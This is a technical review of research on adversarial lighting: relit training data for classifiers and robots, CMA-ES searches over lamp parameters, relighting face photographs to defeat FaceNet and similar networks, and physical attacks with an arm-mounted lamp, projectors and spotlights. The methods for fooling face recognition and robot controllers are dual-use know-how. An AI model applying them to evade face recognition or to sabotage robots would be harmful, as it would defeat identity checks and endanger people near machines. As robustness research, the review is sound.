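Jain and colleagues then replaced half of the training pictures with counterexamples and retrained VGG-16. Its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 95.0% on the Carlini-Wagner pictures made against the original network, and fell only from 98.6% to 98.0% on unchanged pictures. Running the attack again on the retrained network is a harder test than reusing old counterexamples. On a smaller set of 232 pictures, VGG-16 scored 48.3% under the Carlini-Wagner attack before retraining and 87.9% under a new attack afterwards. Training against one attack also helped against the other two.

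ResNet-50 did worse. After retraining on pictures from the gradient sign method, it scored 50.0% under a fresh attack of the same kind and only 33.1% under projected gradient descent. The original ResNet-50 had scored 46.8% and 61.2% under these attacks on the full test set. (The table of fresh attacks can't be used for this comparison because its row for the original ResNet-50 exactly repeats VGG-16's numbers.) The two test sets differ in size, but the fall from 61.2% to 33.1% is too large for that to explain, so retraining seems to have made the network more vulnerable to projected gradient descent.

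Retraining also made the car detector worse on untouched scenes, where its average precision fell from 99.4 to 84.7. On attacked scenes, it rose from 65.9 to 72.8.

None of these retraining tests includes a network trained on randomly rotated objects. For the oranges, the random version accounted for more than half of the gain. Jain and colleagues instead score the pictures on how informative they should be, combining the network's confusion with the picture's similarity to the original. Wide Halton sampling scored higher than every gradient attack on VGG-16.

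Counterexamples made against one network often fooled the other. Pictures made against VGG-16 with the Carlini-Wagner attack cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 99.7% to 58.8%. Pictures made against ResNet-50 with the gradient sign method cut VGG-16's accuracy from 98.6% to 50.9%, slightly more than the same method did when aimed at VGG-16 directly. The difference is probably due to the larger rotations used against ResNet-50, since unusual views are hard for any network trained on ordinary ones. These figures are more reliable than the transfer rates for adversarial light, because Jain and colleagues measured each network's accuracy before the change. They did not test the networks on photographs.

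### Relit training data in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work on training with changed light comes from robotics, where researchers test the trained systems under real lamps. They choose or measure the lights in advance instead of searching for lights that cause errors. Their results therefore show whether training with varied light helps, but not whether adversarial light helps more.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, relit recordings of people guiding a robot arm. Their program estimates the surface normals and materials in the first frame of a recording, renders that frame under a new environment map, and uses a video model to apply the new lighting to the remaining frames. They added 60 relit recordings to 200 originals and tested the robot about 1,000 times. Under six lights absent from the original recordings, the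 average success rate was 38.75 percentage points higher than without relighting and 33 points higher than with random changes of brightness and colour, the usual simpler substitute.

That average counts reaching the object as a separate success. The robot completed the whole task in about 20% of trials, compared with 9% without relighting, and almost never under strong red, green or blue light. Jin and colleagues also matched the relit recordings to the six test lights, so the robot had trained on approximations of the test conditions. They attribute some failures to reflections that their coarse environment maps could not reproduce.

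Training on new light can make a network worse at what it already does well. In *RoHIL*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used relit video to further train a robot that had learned to insert a USB plug almost perfectly under one light. When all the replayed experience from the robot's own attempts was relit, the robot succeeded in 33% of trials under the original light and 57% under changed light. Keeping three quarters of that experience in its original light, and penalizing changes from the network's earlier behaviour, raised both rates to 100%, in 30 trials under each light. On four tasks under a strong change of real light, the full method succeeded in 83% to 100% of trials, compared with 13% to 50% for the original robot.

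A robot can also become more robust to changes in lighting without training on new lighting. *RoboAug* (2026) varies the backgrounds in its training pictures and teaches the network to tell the important regions apart. In tests under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions, the robot succeeded in 75% of trials on one task, compared with 30% using an earlier method. Something similar may have happened with the oranges, whose renderings varied the background and viewing angle as well as the light.

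In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) trained an image-recognition network on pictures of a ray-traced house. They used ten pictures, each under a different light, from each of about 102,000 camera positions. Most training of this kind teaches a network to ignore the light, but Zhu and colleagues added a second task, grouping pictures taken under the same light, so that the network also had to represent the lighting. They then froze the network and trained small networks on top of it to classify photographs and find objects in them. The second task improved results on real photographs, including those in ExDark, a collection taken in poor light. Zhu and colleagues also report promising results when simple edits of brightness, contrast and colour replaced ray-traced light.

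## How often a change of light alone flips a decision, 2021 to 2022

A network can train on a wide range of lighting and still fail when the lights move slightly. Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, trained classifiers on half a million images rendered under random lamps, then adjusted only the lamps in new scenes from the same range. For 42% of the scenes their standard network classified correctly, a search found slightly different lighting that made it fail. They first posted the work in 2021, and a later version was titled *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*.

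That rate is for the worst lighting a search can find near each scene. Unoptimized lighting causes fewer errors. In a simulated kitchen with 27 preset kinds of lighting, large networks left the right answer out of their top five guesses in less than 10% of pictures, as long as the object was big enough in the frame.

### Half a million images under random lamps

Each of Madan and colleagues' scenes contained one object from one of 11 categories and between one and four rectangular lamps. A lamp had 11 parameters:

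- three for its position, in a random direction from the object and 1 to 8 units away
- three for the point it faced
- two for its height and width, each between 0.1 and 5 units
- three for the strength of its red, green and blue light, each between 0 and 1

The camera had 10 more, also random, so the object could appear from any side and any way up. The renderer was Redner, the ray tracer that Jain and colleagues had used. All objects had the same plain material, part matte and part glossy, so that the networks could not learn to recognise a category by its colour or pattern.

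Madan and colleagues drew their test scenes from the same ranges as the training scenes to rule out biased training data as a cause of errors. Other researchers had often blamed such bias, reasoning that a network fails on an odd view or light because it has never seen one. If the search is limited to lamps within the training ranges, no error can come from a kind of light missing from the training data.

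Even a scene whose parameters all stay within the ranges may be unlike any training image. A scene with one lamp has 21 parameters. Splitting each range in half gives $2^{21}$, or about 2.1 million, combinations of halves, but only about 125,000 of the training images had one lamp, so most combinations never occurred in training, even at this coarse resolution. A scene with four lamps has 54 parameters, and the training images cover a far smaller fraction of those combinations.

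### One round of CMA-ES

The search method was CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. One can picture the normal distribution from which it draws new scenes as a cloud of points. The mean $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud, and the covariance matrix $C$ gives its width in every direction. Madan and colleagues put the first centre at the lighting of a correctly classified scene. Each round then has three steps:

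1. Draw a batch of new lightings from the cloud, render them and classify the images.
2. Rank them by the probability of the correct class, lowest first. If the network has misclassified any of them, stop.
3. Keep the best $k$ and use them to move and reshape the cloud.

In a simplified form close to the one that Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023) give in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, the update is

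$$\mu'=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,x_i,\qquad C'=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top},$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th best lighting and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, with larger weights for better lightings. The full algorithm mixes $C'$ with the old matrix, and it adjusts the overall size of the cloud separately.

Suppose that the search can change only a lamp's sideways position and its brightness, both in percent of their range. The cloud starts at (50, 50) with a standard deviation of 5 in each direction, and the first batch is:

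| Position | Brightness | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 45 | 0.55 |
| 54 | 47 | 0.62 |
| 48 | 46 | 0.74 |
| 52 | 56 | 0.79 |
| 46 | 52 | 0.83 |
| 44 | 49 | 0.85 |

All six labels are still correct. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for the best three, the centre shifts to (54.5, 45.8), which moves the lamp further right and dims it. The cloud's standard deviation grows from 5 to 6.7 along the diagonal that combines "right" with "dimmer" and shrinks to 1.8 across it, so the next batch will mostly vary along that diagonal.

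Madan and colleagues stopped each search after 15 rounds if nothing had fooled the network. By default, their CMA-ES program tries 11 renderings per round for one lamp and 15 for four, so a full search took 165 to 225 renderings if they kept that setting. A single finite-difference gradient for the same scenes would need 22 to 88 renderings.

The method suits a few dozen parameters because its matrix is then small enough to estimate. The matrix has 66 separate entries for 11 parameters and 990 for 44, which can be estimated roughly from a few hundred samples. For the 150,528 colour values of an ordinary input picture, it would have about 11 billion. Random search becomes impractical with far fewer parameters. If the lightings that fool a network fill a tenth of the range in each of three parameters, one random draw in a thousand finds them. With 11 parameters, one draw in a hundred billion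 does.

CMA-ES also uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a drop in the network's confidence from 0.9999 to 0.9998 still counts as an improvement. This helps when the confidence is so high that gradient descent would start slowly.

Madan and colleagues report that they had difficulty finding errors in their scenes by gradient descent through the differentiable renderer, which they attribute to the small number of parameters. Venkatesh and colleagues point to another cause, jumps in the loss, which can occur when, for example, an object turns and uncovers part of the background. This explanation applies more to cameras than to lamps. Venkatesh and colleagues propose alternating gradient descent with CMA-ES, improving each candidate with a few gradient steps before CMA-ES ranks it.

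### Success rates for seven networks

Madan and colleagues tested three kinds of convolutional network and two kinds of vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Two of the convolutional networks had designs meant to keep their answers stable when a picture shifts sideways. The earlier version of the work gave lower rates for every network:

| Network | Flipped by light alone | In the earlier version |
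|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 42% | 33% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 36% | 23% |
| Anti-aliased network | 40% | 20% |
| Shift-invariant network | 25% | 24% |
| ViT | 65% | 54% |
| DeiT | 51% | 41% |
| DeiT, distilled | 55% | 52% |

Each rate in the middle column is an average over ten runs with 20 starting scenes each. With these 200 scenes, the 95% confidence interval for ResNet18 is about 35% to 49%. The difference between ResNet18 and the anti-aliased network could therefore be due to chance, but ViT's higher rate is not. The anti-aliased network's rate doubled between the two versions, which is also not due to chance if the earlier version used a similar number of scenes. The rates therefore depend on details of the set-up as well as on the network. By comparison, moving the camera instead of the lamps flipped 71% of ResNet18's correct answers.

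The successful changes were small, on average about 4.5% to 7% of a parameter's range. If a lamp's position coordinate runs from −8 to 8, then 5% of its range is 0.8 units. Moving a lamp sideways by this much when it is 4.5 units from the object changes the direction of its light by about 10 degrees. Moving it 0.8 units closer instead makes its light on the object almost 50% stronger, or nearly three times as strong if the lamp starts only 2 units away. A person would notice some of these changes, but few would stop anyone from recognising a well-lit object.

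The 42% also excludes the scenes that ResNet18 got wrong before the search changed the lamps. ResNet18 classified about 75% of the test images correctly, so out of 100 images, about 25 were wrong from the start, about 31 were right but could be flipped, and about 44 were right and could not be flipped by the search. An attacker could therefore get a wrong answer on about 56 images, counting the first two groups. For accidental errors, the 25 matter most, because nobody is moving the lamps to mislead the network.

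The 25% error rate was measured under random light from the full range. If lighting contributed much to those errors, replacing all the lamps at random a couple of hundred times might well flip more than 42% of the correctly classified scenes. The search's interesting result is how close the failures are to the original scenes. Testing random changes at the same small distance from each scene would show how much of that closeness is due to CMA-ES.

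### What these scenes leave the network to work with

An accuracy of 75% is low for 11 categories, and the network probably classified many of the images it got right by only a small margin. The same search would very likely succeed less often against a network with 98% accuracy.

The plain material matters even more. The print on a real cereal box stays visible under almost any lighting, but a textureless object has only shading inside its outline, and the light controls all of it. Madan and colleagues had a good reason to remove texture, since they wanted the networks to rely on shape, but removing it probably makes their rates too high to apply to everyday photographs.

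Some of the scenes must also have been hard for anyone. The lamps stood in random directions, so each had an even chance of being on the far side of the object from the camera. Averaged over one to four lamps, all of them were on the far side in about 23% of scenes:

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}\right)\approx 0.23 .$$

The camera then saw mostly the shaded side. Many lamps were also strongly tinted because the three colour strengths were independent. The lights were physically possible, unlike some that spherical harmonics allow, but they were not typical of a street or a kitchen.

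Finally, half a million images is a small training set by current standards. It is less than half the size of ImageNet, and renderings of the same 3D models vary much less than photographs of different objects. Transformers usually need more training data than convolutional networks, which may be one reason all three did worse here.

The work's tests on photographs provide no evidence about lighting, because the program that generated new views of ImageNet pictures could move the camera but could not change the light. The abstract says that the findings extend to photographs, but the tests on them changed only the viewpoint.

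### The class-boundary explanation

Madan and colleagues favour a geometric explanation for why networks trained on unbiased data still fail so close to scenes they get right. In high-dimensional data, most points lie close to the true boundary between classes, so even a slightly misplaced boundary in the network leaves errors near almost every point.

A simple case shows the effect. Take $N$ parameters, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the class depend on whether their sum is above or below $N/2$. The shortest route from a random point to the boundary changes every parameter by the same amount, which is on average about

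$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt N}.$$

That is 6.9% of the range for 11 parameters and 3.5% for 44. If the boundary were this simple, we would expect changes of about a few percent per parameter, like those in the lighting search. The match may be a coincidence, because nobody knows what a network's boundary looks like in the space of lighting parameters.

Two findings support the explanation. The first is that errors in the rendered scenes were scattered over the whole range of camera and light parameters, with no clear pattern separating them from the correct answers, so there was no particular kind of bad light that more training pictures could have covered.

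Madan and colleagues also tested artificial data without any pictures. They trained networks to classify lists of random numbers into two classes, drawn from a distribution they knew exactly. Test accuracy was high except with 1,000 examples in 100 or 500 dimensions. They then ran CMA-ES from 1,000 correctly classified points, for up to 1,500 rounds, to look for errors inside the same distribution. This experiment removes the objection about low accuracy.

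The explanation fits the artificial data, which consists of lists of numbers, better than it fits lighting. Changing those numbers can change the true class, but a chair is still a chair under any light, so the space of lighting parameters has no true class boundary. For the explanation to apply to lighting, the boundary must lie between images, which means a chair and an object from another category must look nearly alike under some light and from some angle. That is plausible for untextured objects seen from random sides, when little more than an outline remains, but such close resemblances should be rarer in photographs that show colour and print.

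The retraining experiments also used the artificial data. After finding a network that withstood the search on lists of 20 numbers, Madan and colleagues repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 examples. To find out where its robustness had come from, they varied one source of chance each time: the random order of training, the sample of examples or the starting weights. These networks never processed an image, so the experiments cannot show that retraining protects an image classifier against new light.

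Venkatesh and colleagues trained on rendered images. They made a set of 3D traffic signs, limited the scene parameters to conditions a car might plausibly meet, and used their combined search to find hard examples during training. They report the best robustness so far on that task. Their search changed the viewpoint, light and material together, so the result doesn't measure robustness to light alone.

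### Light that nobody optimized

Most changes of light in the world are accidental, so the average error over ordinary lights matters at least as much as the worst case. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, included a small test of this kind. They rendered 30 objects relevant to traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in random positions and rotations, and classified the images with Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They repeated this under three settings, all with white light from directly above plus even background light:

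| Setting | Light from above | Background light |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Dark | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Across objects, the median of the largest accuracy difference between any two lighting settings was 2.29 percentage points. That is large relative to the median accuracy over all settings, which was only 3.09% because the network failed on nearly every unusual pose. With so few correct answers, a change of light could make little absolute difference by turning correct answers into wrong ones.

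Alcorn and colleagues also compared the wrong labels the network gave under three lighting settings. For each object, they listed the 50 most frequent labels under each setting, then divided the number of labels on all three lists by the number on any of them. The median was 47.10%, or between 29 and 36 shared labels out of 50. Light changed some of the labels, but pose had more influence on what the network misclassified an object as.

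The test reveals little about the effect of the light's direction or colour, since the lamp always pointed straight down and stayed white. The 36 ordinary views of each object that were rendered to check the quality of the 3D models would have been better for studying the effect of light. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of those views correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, used far more varied light. They placed 92 models of everyday objects, such as cups and hammers, in a rendered kitchen under 27 environment maps, ranging from dark to overexposed and including coloured sunlight and moonlight. They rendered 272,000 images while changing one thing at a time: the object's rotation, its size, the height of the camera, the camera's position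 around the object, or another object standing in the way. For each change, they computed the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct. They did not compute this share for changes of light, and they averaged their results over the 27 environments, so the results contain no flip rate for lighting.

One measurement by Ruiz and colleagues still limits how many errors the varied light could have caused. Before shrinking the objects, they measured how often the right answer was among a network's top five guesses. For the two largest networks, it was 93.8% (ConvNext-L, a convolutional network) and 90.5% (Swin-L, a transformer). If these figures cover all 27 environments, as the design of the dataset implies, the light caused errors in at most 6.2% of the pictures for ConvNext-L and 9.5% for Swin-L, and some of those errors surely had other causes.

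These limits are not directly comparable with the 42%, because a network's first guess can become wrong while the right answer stays in its top five. Ruiz and colleagues avoided using first guesses because the object stood on a dining table. "Dining table" is also an ImageNet class, so it was often the first guess and not exactly wrong.

An attacker who chooses the light can succeed often even when the average error rate is low. An error rate of 6.2% over 27 environments is an average of 1.7 failures per object. If the failures were spread evenly, every object would fail in at least one environment, and an attacker who could choose among all 27 would always succeed. The attacker would gain almost nothing if the failures were concentrated on a few difficult objects. A breakdown by object and environment would show which case is closer to the truth.

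Ruiz and colleagues offer indirect evidence on which networks are less affected by changes in light. When the camera moves around the object, the light changes along with the view, because the window may end up behind the object or behind the camera. When the object turns in front of a fixed camera, the light stays the same. ConvNext, a convolutional network, kept more of its correct answers than Swin, a transformer, in both tests, but its lead was larger when the light changed too. Madan and colleagues' transformers were also easier to fool with light than their convolutional networks. In Ruiz and colleagues' kitchen scene, larger networks and networks trained on more data kept more correct answers under every change tested.

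### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work more often measures how much lighting shifts a model's internal scores than how often it changes a label. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) examines the scoring of programs that create 3D objects from a written description. Models such as CLIP usually do this scoring by rating how well a picture matches a text. The paper used eight environment maps whose exposure differed by up to 5.25 stops, a factor of 38 in brightness. A map's brightness correlated with the average shift in score at 0.84, but with only eight maps, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.3 to 0.97. The paper also notes that brightness may stand in for other differences between the maps, and that some of the lighting would affect what a person can see.

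CLIP can also classify a picture by comparing its scores for several labels. If darkening the image lowers all the scores equally, the answer doesn't change. A change of light flips the decision only if it lowers the right label's score by more than another label's, and we can't tell from an average shift in scores how often that happens.

*PI-Light* (2026), which presents a method for relighting photographs, includes a measurement that suggests more stability. It compares pictures using DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels. The network's internal representations of the same scene under different light had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Degrading the picture while keeping the light fixed lowered the similarity to 0.90. However, the measurement covers only a few example images, and the researchers had chosen the layer of the network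 that best ignored light.

Zhu and colleagues report that training on pictures with artificially varied light helps but still leaves networks less robust than people. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the camera, because ordinary sensors record a narrower range of brightness than the eye and do not adapt as well. If so, a better classifier could not close the gap entirely, because the picture would still lack the detail lost in black shadows and white highlights.

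Robotics researchers now test light separately from other changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the colour and direction of the light, the strength of highlights and the presence of shadows in simulated robot-arm tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses three lighting set-ups and keeps the instruction, object layout and success test the same, so any change in performance must come from how the scene looks. A robot makes many decisions during one task and can recover from some mistakes, so its failure rate under new light may be higher or lower than the share of single decisions that the light flips.

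## Reproducing optimized light in front of a camera, 2021 to 2026

Every optimized light described so far existed only inside a renderer. Since 2021, a few research groups have computed a misleading light, reproduced it with real equipment and photographed the result. Part of the effect usually remained. In a test on one volunteer, a lamp placed to match the computed light lowered a face recognition network's similarity score by 0.12, compared with 0.40 in the computed picture. Projectors have done better, causing wrong answers in 75% of classifications from new camera positions in a 2026 test. But a projector can put a detailed pattern on an object, which ordinary lamps and skies cannot.

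### Relighting a photograph without its albedo

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, attacked photographs of faces instead of 3D models. A scene file lists the albedo of each surface, but a photograph contains only the product of albedo and shading. They avoided having to separate the two by using a ratio. For a matte surface, the old and new brightness of pixel $j$ are

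$$I_j=\rho_j\,S(\mathbf n_j,U),\qquad I'_j=\rho_j\,S(\mathbf n_j,U'),\qquad S(\mathbf n,U)=\sum_{l=0}^{2}\sum_{m=-l}^{l}A_l\,U_{lm}\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n),$$

where $U$ is the old light, $U'$ the new one and $S$ the shading from the nine-coefficient formula. Dividing one brightness by the other cancels the albedo:

$$I'_j=I_j\,\frac{S(\mathbf n_j,U')}{S(\mathbf n_j,U)} .$$

Suppose that a point on a cheek has brightness 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, an old shading of 0.6 and a new shading of 0.5. Its new brightness is $0.30\times0.5/0.6=0.25$. The skin's albedo is 0.5, but the calculation never uses it. The derivative is just as simple:

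$$\frac{\partial I'_j}{\partial U'_{lm}}=\frac{I_j}{S(\mathbf n_j,U)}\,A_l\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf n_j).$$

The formula still needs the surface normals and the old light, which Zhang and colleagues estimated from the photograph with existing methods. It also keeps any effects that the shading model leaves out, so the nose's shadow on the cheek or a highlight on the forehead stays in the same place when the light moves. Where the old shading was close to zero, the division amplifies noise.

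The ratio applies to amounts of light, not to the values stored in ordinary image files. Halving a stored value cuts the light it represents to roughly 22%, so a program that applies the ratio directly to stored values exaggerates every change.

### A search over nine numbers

Face recognition networks turn each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. A program then compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the program reports that both photographs show the same person.

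The attack looks for light that moves a photograph's embedding away from its original position:

$$\min_{U'}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi(I'),\phi(I)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{l,m}|U'_{lm}-U_{lm}|\le\epsilon ,$$

where $\phi$ is the network. It takes ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$ and uses only the sign of each derivative, so a coefficient reaches the limit only if it moves the same way every time. At the original light, the similarity is exactly 1, its maximum, and the slope is zero. A search that starts there has no useful direction for its first step unless it begins with a small random change.

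All colours share the same nine coefficients, so the search can make the light stronger or weaker from any side but cannot tint it, unlike the 147-coefficient search by Liu and colleagues.

A small limit also keeps the light close to something that could exist. The starting light in the earlier worked example has an average coefficient of 1 and a band-1 coefficient of 0.4. For every light within 0.4 of it, the ratio of the combined band-1 coefficients to the average stays below 1.73, the maximum for real light. Within 0.8, the ratio can reach 8. Zhang and colleagues used limits of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so some of the lights behind their strongest results may have been impossible to build.

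Zhang and colleagues also trained a network, ARNet, to predict an adversarial light in one step. One part estimates the light in the photograph and summarizes the face. A small middle part turns the estimated light into an adversarial one, and a rendering part draws the face under it. They first trained the estimating and rendering parts on ordinary relighting, then froze both and trained the middle part to lower the similarity, with a penalty on the average pixel change. ARNet puts no limit on the lighting coefficients themselves. In one version, the summary of the face sets some of the middle part's weights, so that it can produce different lights for different faces.

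### Three face recognition networks

The tests used two public collections of celebrity photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2. Zhang and colleagues took sixteen photographs per person, relit eight and compared them with the untouched eight of everyone in the collection. They measured the results with AUC, the area under a curve of correct matches against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen pair of photographs of the same person gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of different people. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of such comparisons that come out in the wrong order. On CelebA, with every light chosen to mislead FaceNet, these shares were:

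| Light on the photograph | FaceNet | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Random, limit 0.4 | 0.7% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| Optimized, limit 0.4 | 10.5% | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Random, limit 0.8 | 4.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| Optimized, limit 0.8 | 27.6% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Predicted by ARNet | 3.7% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Optimization clearly mattered, since at a limit of 0.4 random light barely affected FaceNet, while optimized light put one comparison in ten in the wrong order. But the search had ten steps and random light only one draw. The paper also gives two accounts of how the random lights were applied, one using the ratio formula and the other a relighting network, so some of the difference may come from how the pictures were made.

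The optimized light worked about as well on networks the search had not used. At a limit of 0.4, light optimized only against FaceNet added 10.1 percentage points of wrong comparisons on FaceNet, 10.7 on ArcFace and 11.3 on CosFace. ARNet's light added nearly three times as many errors on ArcFace as on FaceNet. The most likely explanation is that the search finds light that makes any face hard to recognize, rather than light that exploits a peculiarity of one network.

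Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people would still recognize the faces. They used automatic measures of image quality instead. The score on one of these, BRISQUE (higher is worse), rose from 33.5 for the original CelebA photographs to 39.9 at a limit of 0.4 and 44.7 at 0.8. At both limits, FaceNet was most sensitive to light from below.

AUC does not measure the attack's success rate, because a real system uses one fixed threshold, often a strict one, and may reject many more relit photographs than one would expect from the AUC.

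Later work has used face relighting against other programs. In *Lighting is Unreliable*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) relit videos to disrupt programs that measure heart rate from a person's face. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* combines relighting with pixel noise to keep face-swapping programs from extracting a person's identity.

### A lamp on a robotic arm

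To reproduce an adversarial light, Zhang and colleagues mounted a bulb on a robotic arm. They steered it with a method from the conservation of murals and other cultural heritage, where inspectors try to photograph a surface under exactly the same light as years before, so that any difference between the photographs is real damage. In *Active Lighting Recurrence by Parallel Lighting Analogy for Fine-Grained Change Detection*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2020) first estimate the surface's normals and albedo from about a dozen photographs lit from different sides. They then move the lamp in small steps, because they don't know its position relative to the camera. The procedure takes less than three minutes, including the first photographs.

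The version for faces replaces their single light direction with nine coefficients and repeats four steps:

1. Take a new picture and calculate its lighting coefficients. With the normals and albedo known, brightness depends linearly on the coefficients, so ordinary least squares can find them.
2. Draw two shaded balls, one under the measured light and one under the target light.
3. Compare the brightest spots, which give the lamp's direction, and the size of the circles of equal brightness, which indicates its distance.
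4. Move the lamp a little to reduce the difference.

The test involved one volunteer, photographed once under natural light and once under the lamp. FaceNet compared each picture with a reference photograph of the same person:

| Picture | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.7099 |
| Relit by computer | 0.3107 |
| Photographed under the lamp | 0.5896 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the adversarial light is reproducible. The two relit pictures do look much alike, but the lamp produced only 30% of the drop computed for FaceNet. They give no threshold, so it is unclear whether a real system would have rejected the volunteer at 0.5896. They also report no photograph with the lamp in an arbitrary position for comparison, and a drop of 0.12 might be typical between two photographs of one person under different lamps. Zhang and colleagues published a journal version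 in 2024.

Some of the mismatch was unavoidable, because one lamp cannot produce most sets of nine coefficients. A distant lamp of strength $s$ in direction $\mathbf d$ has the coefficients

$$U_{lm}=s\,Y_{lm}(\mathbf d),$$

so the combined sizes of bands 0, 1 and 2 always have the ratio $1:\sqrt3:\sqrt5$. Only the strength and the two angles of the direction are free. Even room light adds a fourth free number, since it raises band 0 alone. The remaining five degrees of freedom are out of reach. If the target is equally bright on the left and the right, for example, the target ball has two equally bright spots, and the arm can put the lamp at only one of them. A lamp also cannot remove light that is already in the room.

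The mural method avoids this problem because a real lamp produced its target picture, but it assumes that the inspectors still use the same lamp. The optimizer may find light that a real lamp can't produce. Zhang and colleagues observed that their gradient search tended to find light along one main direction, which suits a single lamp, while ARNet tended to choose more complex patterns. They used the gradient search in the physical test.

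### Projectors

A projector can light each point of a surface separately, so the effects of its changes don't cancel as they do for a lamp. An attacker can use it to temporarily change the object's apparent colors point by point.

Smooth spherical-harmonic light depends only on direction, so two points with the same normal receive the same light, and a flat wall gets a single uniform shade. On the same wall, the projector in the 2026 test had 800 by 800 adjustable pixels, or 1.92 million colour values, compared with nine coefficients for spherical-harmonic light. Results with projectors are therefore weak evidence of how often a different lamp or sky would fool a classifier.

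The difficulty is predicting what the camera will record. In *Optical Adversarial Attack*, Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) found that patterns computed in the usual way failed without calibration, because a projector's brightness is not proportional to the pixel value and different parts of a scene reflect its colours differently. They accounted for both effects when searching for a pattern, and fooled classifiers on real 3D objects with other lights on. *SPAA* (2020) predicts the photograph with a trained network and uses a mask to exclude points the projector cannot reach. *CAPAA* (2025) looks for one pattern that fools several classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) lists an attack on 3D face scanners, which measure depth by projecting patterns. That attack computes its light with a Lambertian reflectance model.

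SPAA and CAPAA tie their prediction to particular camera positions. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, instead fit a 3D model of the scene that works from new positions. They photograph the object from 18 positions while projecting black, white, grey, a calibration pattern and a coloured pattern. The model consists of many small, soft-edged discs, each with its own position, orientation, albedo and roughness. Leaving out the projector's blur, the predicted brightness of a pixel is

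$$\hat I=\Big(f_r\,G\,x^{\gamma_p}\cos\theta+L_{\text{amb}}\Big)^{1/\gamma_c},$$

clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Here $x$ is the value sent to the projector, $G$ its power and $\gamma_p$ its brightness curve. The surface contributes its BRDF $f_r$ and the angle $\theta$ between its normal and the projector's beam. $L_{\text{amb}}$ is the remaining light from the room and from other surfaces, and $\gamma_c$ is the camera's curve.

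The pictures taken under black and white projections show why the model can separate these parts. With a black projection, almost all the light comes from the room. The extra light in the white picture comes from the projector and depends on the surface's reflectance and normal. Comparing the two from many viewpoints leaves fewer combinations of these parts that fit the pictures.

The search starts from a uniform grey projection, so it can darken points as well as brighten them. In each of 30 rounds, it renders all 18 views and adds up the scores that three classifiers give the correct class. If the attack is too weak or the colour change is small, it changes the pattern to lower those scores. Otherwise it makes the pattern less visible. Fitting the model takes about 15 minutes, and the attack takes another 30 to 45.

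Han and colleagues projected the finished patterns onto five real scenes and photographed each from 20 new positions. With three classifiers and three settings for visibility, that makes 900 decisions per method:

| Method | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.33% | 7.22% |
| CAPAA | 56.89% | 18.78% |
| VIPA | 74.89% | 32.00% |

The patterns were faint. The reported image quality corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 intensity levels, which is smaller than in the lighting attacks by Zeng and colleagues.

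The 74.89% probably includes some errors that the pattern did not cause. Han and colleagues define the correct class as the one a classifier chooses most often across the original views under grey light. An error caused only by an unusual viewing angle therefore counts as a success, and some test positions were more than 50 degrees to the side. Han and colleagues do not subtract such errors or test a random pattern of the same strength. The 32% is firmer evidence, since a classifier seldom gives one particular wrong answer by accident.

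On three other scenes, using 18 views in the search instead of one raised the success rate from 50.74% to 90.93% for any wrong answer, and from 10.18% to 51.48% for a chosen wrong answer. The rates with 18 views are well above those on the first five scenes, so the choice of objects matters a great deal.

### Spotlights and flashlights

Some tests use simpler equipment that is closer to ordinary lighting. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, optimized a coloured spotlight in a simulator and then set up a real one beside a robot arm. The network controlling the arm takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Six numbers described the spotlight: three for colour and one each for intensity, height and beam width. The researchers tried 300 settings in their search and scored each by how far the arm strayed and whether the task failed.

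In one set of simulated tasks, the robot succeeded in 81.2% of attempts under normal light, 15.4% under random spotlights and none under the optimized spotlight. Random spotlights were therefore enough to cause most of the drop. Because their average success rate was so low, the worst of 300 random settings might well have reduced it to zero too.

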